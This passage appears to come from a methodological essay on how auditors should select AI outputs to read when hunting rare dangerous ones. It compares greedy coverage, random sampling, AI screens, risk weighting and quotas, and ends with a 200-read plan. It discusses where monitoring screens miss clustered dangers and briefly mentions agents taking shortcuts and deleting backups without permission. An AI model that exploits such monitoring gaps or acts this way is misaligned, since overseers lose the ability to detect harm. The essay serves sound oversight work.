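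Maurer and Bennette attribute this to the score, which gives credit for an error near confident predictions even if the classifier was unsure about the error itself. Reading the least confident predictions finds more errors, and enough of them lie near confident predictions to raise the total score. Maurer and Bennette were promoting their own score, but this comparison used Bansal and Weld's.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, added random selection to the comparison, using photographs of pets, faces and footwear. In each of 1,000 runs, every method could inspect 50 of 2,000 images. They measured spread as the average distance from an image to the nearest inspected one. Random selection did about as well on this measure as the coverage-based search, which is designed to spread out its selections.

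The coverage-based search found more errors than random reading, but it also chose predictions with lower confidence, where errors are more common. Relative to the number of errors that the confidence scores implied, it did about as well as random reading. The paper's own method, which looked for images where a smaller change flipped the classifier's answer than was usual for images of similar confidence, did better. On the pet images, it found errors at four times the implied rate after 20 reads and at more than twice the implied rate after 50.

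In these experiments, information about each item was more useful than the distances between items. An auditor of a language model doesn't usually have a comparable score for how likely an output is to be harmful. The classifiers in the 2020 study also got between 6% and 19% of their test images wrong, so errors were much more common than the dangerous outputs an auditor worries about.

### Choosing items for people to evaluate

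More recent comparisons mostly concern estimation, but one tests extending a representative's verdict to nearby outputs, which an audit depends on. Zouhar and colleagues wanted to rank translation systems using human scores for only part of a test set. In one experiment, they grouped the items with k-means and chose the item nearest the centre of each group. They then either counted each chosen item once or weighted it by the size of its group, as if every item in the group would have scored the same. The table shows how closely the resulting rankings matched the ranking from the whole test set. Random choice scored 91.6% on this measure.

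| Items grouped by | Each representative counts once | Each representative stands for its group |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| Translations | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Representatives did slightly better than randomly chosen items, but the advantage disappeared when they were weighted to stand for their groups. Some of the loss may come from the weighting, because unequal weights let a few items dominate the result. The loss is still a reason for caution about extending a representative's verdict to its group, especially because it occurred in a task where a wrong extension changes an average only slightly.

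Random choice also estimated the systems' average scores most accurately. Its average error was 0.008, compared with 0.028 to 0.055 for the five main selection methods that Zouhar and colleagues tested.

Selecting prompts by similarity rather than at random made hardly any difference to how language models ranked on a benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) selects the largest set of prompts in which no two are close together. Every prompt left out must be close to a selected one, or it could have been added, so the selection is a full cover. Its rankings differed slightly from those of random sampling, which the paper attributes to such rules giving less weight to dense regions. Clustering methods that select in proportion to density matched random sampling almost exactly. With 20% of the prompts, the correlation with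 the full ranking was 0.987 for k-medoids, 0.984 for k-means and 0.986 for random sampling.

A near-best cover may also be no better than a random one on new data. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) uses greedy selection to assemble small pools of language models that complement each other. Greedy selection came close to the best possible coverage on the data used to choose the pool. On held-out data, the pair it chose beat 78% of random pairs on one test set and only 50% on another. Many different pairs were nearly as good as the best, so a random pair was often good enough. If many different selections from an auditor's log also reach nearly the same coverage, the 1 − 1/e bound would be little help in deciding whether greedy selection is worth using.

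Covering every category doesn't guarantee finding the worst cases either. In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) tested five small models on 120 scripted tasks involving five kinds of memory failure, such as revealing one user's information to another. They measured how well a fifth of the tasks identified the two models with the lowest pass rates. On average, random subsets identified 60% of these models, clustering 50%, and sampling from each kind of failure 35%. These averages are rough because there were only two models to identify.

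The paper's own greedy selector identified both models, but its objective included identifying them, and it chose tasks using the models' known results, which auditors don't have for outputs they haven't read. Most of its success at ranking the models came from one feature, the spread in the models' pass rates on each task. Without that feature, the correlation with the full ranking fell from 0.975 to 0.308.

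### Auditing a web corpus with equal samples

*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) compares four rules for choosing documents to audit from 26.5 million Slovak web pages. The audit looked for systematic defects, such as spam and pages in the wrong language. Each rule selected 300 documents, and the same AI model read each sample and proposed filters to pick out defective pages. A native speaker then judged pages from many of these filters without knowing where the pages came from. A filter counted as valid if the speaker had judged at least five of its pages and found at least half of them defective.

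| How the 300 documents were chosen | Valid filters |
|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 2 |
| Low confidence that the page is in Slovak | 4 |
| Language detectors disagree | 2 |
| At least 100 near-copies in the corpus | 2 |

An AI agent that could search the corpus and choose its own documents produced two or three valid filters per run, so it didn't beat the best fixed rule. It read fewer than 200 documents each time, but its runs cost at least twice as much.

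Random choice found the largest defect, a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3% of the corpus. A random sample of 300 documents would include about 16 of these pages. The rule based on near-copies, which comes closest to choosing from crowded regions, could not have found this network because none of the network's pages had enough near-copies to qualify.

Selecting pages with low language confidence revealed a much smaller defect, a spam network of 1,717 pages. A random sample of 300 would have only about a 2% chance of including any of them. Auditors hope to find rare problems like this, and the rule that found it selected pages for a suspicious trait rather than for how well they covered the corpus. Since each rule ran only once, the difference between four valid filters and two could be luck. None of the rules used distances between embeddings.

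### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have compared greedy set cover with uniform random reading for finding rare dangerous outputs of current models. *Hodoscope* comes closest, but it doesn't include greedy set cover, and its rarest misbehaviour made up 1.1% of the actions, more than six times the share of dangerous outputs in the log of 10,000. *Evaluating Interactive 2D Visualization as a Sample Selection Strategy* (2026) checks whether selection rules miss rare classes, but it sets a generous threshold for one of its data sets, where a class of body postures or movements counts as rare if it makes up less than 10% of the data.

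A proper test would take a lot of work because someone would have to judge every output in a log to find the dangerous ones each rule missed. If one output in 1,000 were dangerous, a log of 10,000 would contain only about ten, so researchers would need many such logs to tell two rules apart. Planting dangerous outputs in a log of safe ones would take less work, but whoever planted them would also decide how closely they resembled the safe ones, and that choice could determine which rule did better.

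## What other ways of choosing can guarantee

Nobody has yet shown that a greedy cover finds rare dangerous outputs better than random reading. An auditor can supplement or replace the cover with methods that assume nothing about where the dangerous outputs lie, or with methods that use information about danger. Each method uses reads that could have gone to the cover.

### Random reads with known probabilities

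If an auditor reads 200 outputs chosen uniformly at random and judges them all safe, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than about 1.5% of the log is dangerous.

The bound needs no embedding or radius, but it is weak when dangerous outputs are rare. If the auditor read 200 random outputs from the log of 10,000 and found none dangerous, the bound would still allow almost 150 dangerous outputs in the log, which contains 17. The auditor would need to read about 1,600 random outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those 17.

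In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors question AI researchers about work that AI systems did for them. By the same arithmetic, if the researchers would fail 5% of such audits, 45 random audits have a 90% chance of including a failure, and 90 have a 99% chance. At lower failure rates, they expect auditors to rely on signs of risk.

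Mistakes by the reader weaken the bound further. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes about 60 clean reads by a perfect reader, about 75 by one who recognises 80% of real cases, and about 120 by one who recognises half. For 200 reads, recognising only 80% of dangerous outputs raises the limit from 1.5% to 1.9%. *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the United States, treats the risk of such mistakes as separate from the risk of an unlucky sample. An auditor who fails to recognise errors would miss them even after examining every item.

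Cover picks don't count as random reads. Suppose an auditor reads a full cover of 90 outputs and 110 random outputs, all of them safe. Only the 110 random reads support a limit, which is 2.7%. Counting all 200 reads would wrongly lower it to 1.5%, because the calculation assumes that each read was equally likely to land on any output in the log. In a real log, greedy selection favours the most central member of each group. If the central members are all safe, the auditor will find all 90 cover picks safe whether the other 9,910 outputs are safe or dangerous.

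Financial auditors follow the same rule. PCAOB's *AS 1105* says that when auditors pick items for a particular reason, such as looking suspicious or unusual, the results "cannot be projected to the entire population".

Outputs don't need equal chances of being read, as long as the auditor knows each chance and none is zero. An output that had a chance p of being read then counts as 1/p outputs. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used such weights to study security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. It deliberately oversampled add-ons with rare flaws, and 38.7% of the sample was vulnerable. Weighting lowered the estimate for all add-ons to 27.3%.

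Weights make an estimate right on average, but a single estimate can still be far off when dangerous outputs are rare. Suppose the auditor picks one output at random from each of the 90 groups in our log. A dangerous output from the isolated group counts as 5 dangerous outputs, and one from the mixed group of 400 counts as 400. The estimated number of dangerous outputs is 5 with a probability of 97%, and 405 with a probability of 3%. The average is exactly 17, the true number, but any single audit would miss it by at least 12.

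An auditor can follow hunches and still give every output a nonzero chance of being read. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) does this by drawing some outputs uniformly at random and the rest by priority. If half the draws are uniform, every output keeps at least half the chance it would have had if all draws were uniform.

The auditor also has to decide before seeing the results when to stop. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 audits in which the auditor recalculated a standard 95% interval after every new transcript, up to 3,000. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, though they were wider.

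The bound on the log holds even if the log is full of near-copies, because the randomness comes from the draw. Near-copies do weaken claims about future outputs. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 520 agent transcripts from only 13 tasks. Attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together, so the 520 transcripts carried about as much information as 30 independent ones. If danger were tied to the task as strongly as success was, 520 clean transcripts would support an upper limit of about 10% on the rate of dangerous transcripts in new tasks, rather than the 0.6% obtained by treating the transcripts as independent.

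### Several random reads in each neighbourhood

With a full cover, the auditor reads only one output from the group of 400 that contains twelve dangerous ones. The auditor can instead read several drawn at random. With ten, the auditor has just over a 26% chance of finding at least one of the twelve. Reaching a 95% chance takes 88 reads, or 99 in a much larger group with the same share of dangerous outputs.

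But the auditor doesn't know which group is mixed. Reading 88 outputs from each of the twenty large groups takes 1,760 reads, while uniform random reading would need about 2,200 for the same chance of finding one of the twelve. Reading by group takes fewer only because it skips every smaller group, including the isolated dangerous one.

Ten clean reads from a single group also support only a weak claim about it, which is that at most about a quarter of the group is dangerous, with 95% confidence. An auditor who makes this claim about all twenty groups could be wrong about any of them. For all twenty claims to hold together with 95% confidence, the limit for each has to rise to about 45%.

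Pooling the groups gives a much tighter bound. Ten clean reads in each of the twenty groups make 200 in total, which bounds the rate across all 8,000 outputs below 1.5%. This bound holds even if the dangerous outputs are concentrated in one group. For a given number of dangerous outputs, the reads are most likely to miss them all when they are spread evenly across the groups, and the 1.5% already allows for that case.

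*AS 2315* likewise lets auditors reduce the sample they need by dividing items into groups that are similar in a characteristic related to the purpose of the audit. The book value of an invoice might qualify. Distance between embeddings qualifies only if it tracks how dangerous the outputs are, and the experiments on negation and changed doses give reason to doubt that it does.

### Coverage weighted by a risk score

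Greedy selection can account for danger if each output has a risk score. The algorithm then picks the output whose uncovered neighbours have the largest total score, instead of the one with the most uncovered neighbours. The 1 − 1/e bound still holds, so k greedy picks cover at least 63% of the largest total score that any k outputs could cover.

This can change which small groups an auditor reads. With 50 reads, plain greedy selection never reaches the isolated group of 5, because the groups of 60 come first. If the outputs in the group of 5 have scores more than twelve times those of the outputs in the groups of 60, the smaller group has a higher total score than any of the larger ones, and the algorithm chooses from it first.

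Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the auditor reads a dangerous output from the mixed group. If each of the 17 dangerous outputs scores 1 and every safe output scores 0, any member of the mixed group covers all twelve of the group's dangerous outputs, so its 388 safe members tie with those twelve for the first pick. If the algorithm breaks the tie at random, it picks a safe output 97% of the time. After a second pick, from the isolated group, the algorithm has covered all the risk in the log, but the auditor has probably read only one dangerous output.

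Breaking ties in favour of the higher score fixes this example, but in a real log the greedy algorithm could still choose a safe output over a dangerous one if the safe one has slightly more neighbours. An auditor who trusts the score should read the outputs with the highest scores, and use weighted coverage only to avoid reading many near-copies of the same problem.

The bound doesn't help if the score is wrong. Covering an output with a score of 0 adds nothing to the total, so the algorithm may leave it uncovered. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) study how to choose arguments to show voters. They want any such weights published in advance, because whoever sets them decides what people will see. An audit has the same problem if the company being audited can adjust the score after seeing the results.

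### Screening by a model

Risk scores most often come from another AI model, which reads every output and flags the suspicious ones. People then read some of the flagged outputs. Suppose the model flags 60% of dangerous outputs and 1% of safe ones. In the log of 10,000, it flags about 10 of the 17 dangerous outputs and about 100 of the 9,983 safe ones. Roughly one flagged output in eleven is dangerous, compared with one in 588 in the whole log, so reading flagged outputs finds dangerous ones about 55 times as fast as reading at random.

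The share of flagged outputs is a poor estimate of the rate of danger. Here it is 1.1%, more than six times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the screen's error rates on cases that people have also judged, and correcting for them. The standard correction is

(share flagged − share of safe outputs flagged) / (share of dangerous outputs flagged − share of safe outputs flagged).

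With the correct figures, this gives (0.011 − 0.01) / (0.6 − 0.01), or 0.17%. But if the auditor believed that the screen flags 0.9% of safe outputs, the estimate would double to 0.34%, and if they believed it flags 1.1%, the estimate would be zero. When dangerous outputs are this rare, nobody can measure the false alarm rate precisely enough for the correction to be useful.

It can fail even when danger is common, because a screen's error rates vary with the material being screened. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI judges that decide whether web agents completed their tasks. One judge recognised 84% of successes among the shortest third of transcripts but only 18% among the longest. In their own partly simulated benchmark, correcting every agent's score with the same error rates left one agent's estimated success rate off by 0.245 on average and never ranked the four agents correctly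 in 250 runs.

A random human check avoids the problem. The auditor starts with a model's prediction for each output, a number between 0 and 1. For each output that a person reads, the auditor adds

(verdict − prediction) / (chance that the output had of being read),

where the verdict is 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe, and then averages over the log. On average over the draws, the added term equals the verdict minus the prediction, so the prediction cancels out. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the model is useless. A good model only makes it more precise. With this method, Ameur and colleagues kept the largest bias below 0.003.

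People therefore have to read some unflagged outputs too, and these should be drawn at random. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) is a good model. Three language models judged whether administrative texts described research, and the study sorted the texts into six groups by how the models voted. People then read a random selection from every group, plus all the texts about the 71 largest research grants and commitments. An audit could treat the most severe kinds of harm as this study treated the largest grants. The design gave 391 texts no chance of selection, so the sample alone can't support any claim about them.

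The July 2026 study of agent benchmarks shows how difficult this is in practice. Its AI scanners looked for four kinds of flaw, such as answers that an agent could find without doing the task. One scanner flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases in which a task left the answer format unclear, or 70%. But people had read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts, so each missed case stood for many more. Weighting the checked transcripts to account for this lowered the estimated success rate to 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%.

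The intervals were wide because there were few confirmed cases, with 62 of the most common kind and only 10 of the rarest. Scanners also differed greatly. With the same instructions, one model caught an estimated 74% of tool failures and another 17%. Even the human verdicts were uncertain, because graders often reasonably disagreed and could see the scanners' output while grading the final test set.

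Carefully dividing human reads between groups makes an estimated rate only slightly more precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a calculated saving of up to 12.9% of the reads when a model predicts human ratings well in one group and badly in another. The division matters far more for finding rare cases, as the factor of 55 above illustrates.

### Quotas and labelled content

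If the auditor already knows which kinds of harm to look for, they can set a quota for each. *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization* (2026) defines quotas as lower and upper limits on how many items the algorithm may choose from each kind. An auditor might require at least ten answers about medicines and at least ten about self-harm, and use greedy selection to cover as much as possible with the remaining reads. According to *Fair Submodular Cover* (2024), the plain greedy method guarantees only half of the best possible coverage with quotas, while more complex algorithms restore the full 1 − 1/e.

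A quota guarantees that the auditor reads some outputs of a given kind, but not that they find the dangerous ones. If 3% of the answers about medicines are dangerous, ten random ones include a dangerous answer only about 26% of the time, the same as in the mixed group. Quotas also require someone to label the outputs before the auditor reads them, and if a model assigns the labels, its mistakes will count some outputs toward the wrong quota.

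Some useful labels can be read directly from the log, without a model. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at agent transcripts that reached a limit or contain error messages, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. They also suggest looking at cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

An auditor can also choose outputs by the labels they cover instead of by distance. Syed and colleagues label each argument in a poll with the reasons it gives. In their example, five arguments for extending a night-bus service give five different reasons, such as safety, cost and access. The best two arguments cover three of the reasons, and two chosen at random cover 2.3 on average. Finding the smallest set of arguments that covers every reason is as hard as set cover in general. For a fixed number of arguments, greedy selection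 has the same 1 − 1/e guarantee.

Labels can separate texts that embeddings place close together, such as the reports of backups deleted with and without permission. But Syed and colleagues point out that an argument counts as covering a reason however badly it argues for that reason. In an audit, a correct answer about a dose and a wrong one would both cover the label "dose", so auditors could leave the wrong one unread. Harms that nobody thought to label aren't counted.

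### A plan for 200 reads

An auditor with 200 reads can combine several of these methods. In the log of 10,000 outputs, a full cover takes 90 reads. The screen flags about 110 outputs, so reading all of them too would leave no reads for a random sample of the log. One reasonable division is 90 reads for the cover, 60 for flagged outputs chosen at random, and 50 for outputs chosen at random from the whole log.

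The table gives the probability that the auditor reads at least one dangerous output from each group. These probabilities hold if greedy selection breaks ties at random and the screen flags each dangerous output independently with a probability of 60%.

| | The isolated group of 5 | The 12 in the group of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cover reads | 100% | 3% |
| 60 flagged reads | 86% | 99% |
| 50 random reads | 2.5% | 5.8% |
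| The whole plan | 100% | 99% |
| The whole plan, if the screen is blind to that group | 100% | 9% |
| 200 random reads instead | 10% | 22% |

If the screen works as assumed, the plan almost always finds both dangerous groups, while 200 random reads would probably find neither. The cover still finds the isolated group if the screen cannot detect it, but if the screen cannot detect the twelve, the chance of finding any of them falls from 99% to 9%.

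The 99% depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The twelve dangerous outputs resemble each other, so a screen that misses one may well miss them all. Suppose the screen has a 60% chance of flagging all twelve and otherwise flags none of them. It still catches 60% of dangerous outputs on average, but the plan's chance of finding any of the twelve drops to about 63%. An auditor who knows only the average can't tell which case applies.

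No other division of the 200 reads would make up for a blind screen. Even if the auditor gave up the cover and used every read on the large groups, ten in each, the chance of finding one of the twelve would be just over 26%. The 50 random reads are meant to catch larger blind spots. If the screen overlooked a kind of danger that made up 5% of the log, the auditor would have a 92% chance of finding it in those 50 reads.

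Testing the screen beforehand helps only if the test cases are realistic. The July 2026 study tested its scanners on artificial violations, including some in which the agent was told to reveal that it had the answers. The scanners flagged nearly all of these, but the researchers considered these violations much less realistic than ones in which the agent reveals nothing. An auditor who planted equally obvious dangerous outputs in the log would overestimate how well the screen works.

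The auditor has to keep the three sets of reads separate in the calculation. If all 50 random reads are safe, they put an upper limit of 5.8% on the rate of dangerous outputs in the log, and the other 150 reads can't lower that limit. Any dangerous output from the cover or the flagged set is a confirmed case, but the auditor shouldn't extrapolate from it to the whole log. Similarly, in financial audits under *AS 2315*, the auditor projects the errors in the random sample onto the items it came from, and adds the errors found among the items they chose to examine in full.

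### What an auditor can truthfully write

To be truthful, a statement about a rate has to name the set of outputs it describes. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from long conversations, has one set of messages drawn in proportion to ordinary use and another chosen to contain many messages that require memory. It never pools the two to compute a rate, and it treats a rate without a named set as undefined. The flagged outputs in the plan are like the second set, so if 9% of them are dangerous, that rate applies only to flagged outputs, not to the model's outputs in general.

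The auditor also needs different words for finding nothing and for being unable to tell. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for signs that benchmark answers had leaked to AI models. They wrote "none" only when they had enough evidence for a negative judgement within the scope they examined, and "not established" when the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a leak. They also tested an automated scorer before relying on it, under the rule that "inconclusive validation does not count as a pass". Similarly, an auditor who can't show that a screen detects danger should report "not established" rather than "none" when the screen flags nothing.

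The sentences below, except the one in the last row, assume that the auditor judged every output they read to be safe. The last row describes the plan's likely result in our log if the screen cannot detect the twelve. The sentences about confidence also assume that the readers recognise every dangerous output.

| Design | The auditor could write | The auditor could not write |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover, 90 reads | "Every output in the log is within the stated radius of one that we judged safe." | "Every output in the log is safe." |
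| Partial cover, 50 reads | "98% of the log is within the stated radius of an output that we judged safe. We did not read the other 200 outputs." | "At least 98% of the log is safe." |
| 200 random reads | "With 95% confidence, less than 1.5% of this log is dangerous." | "The model does not produce dangerous outputs." |
| Ten random reads in each large group | "With 95% confidence, less than 1.5% of the outputs in the large groups, taken together, are dangerous." | "In each large group, less than 1.5% of the outputs are dangerous." |
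| Risk-weighted cover | "No selection of this size could cover more than about 1.6 times as much of the total risk score." | "We covered most of the danger in the log." |
| Screen, all 110 flagged outputs read | "The screen flagged 110 outputs, and we judged all of them safe." | "The log contains no dangerous outputs." |
| The same, plus 50 random unflagged reads | "With 95% confidence, less than 5.8% of the unflagged outputs are dangerous." | "The screen missed nothing." |
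| Quotas of ten | "We read at least ten outputs of each kind on our list." | "The model is safe in every area on our list." |
| The plan for 200 reads | "We found a dangerous output, and all its near neighbours are dangerous too. Our 50 random reads were all safe, so with 95% confidence less than 5.8% of the log is dangerous." | "Apart from this group, the log is safe." |
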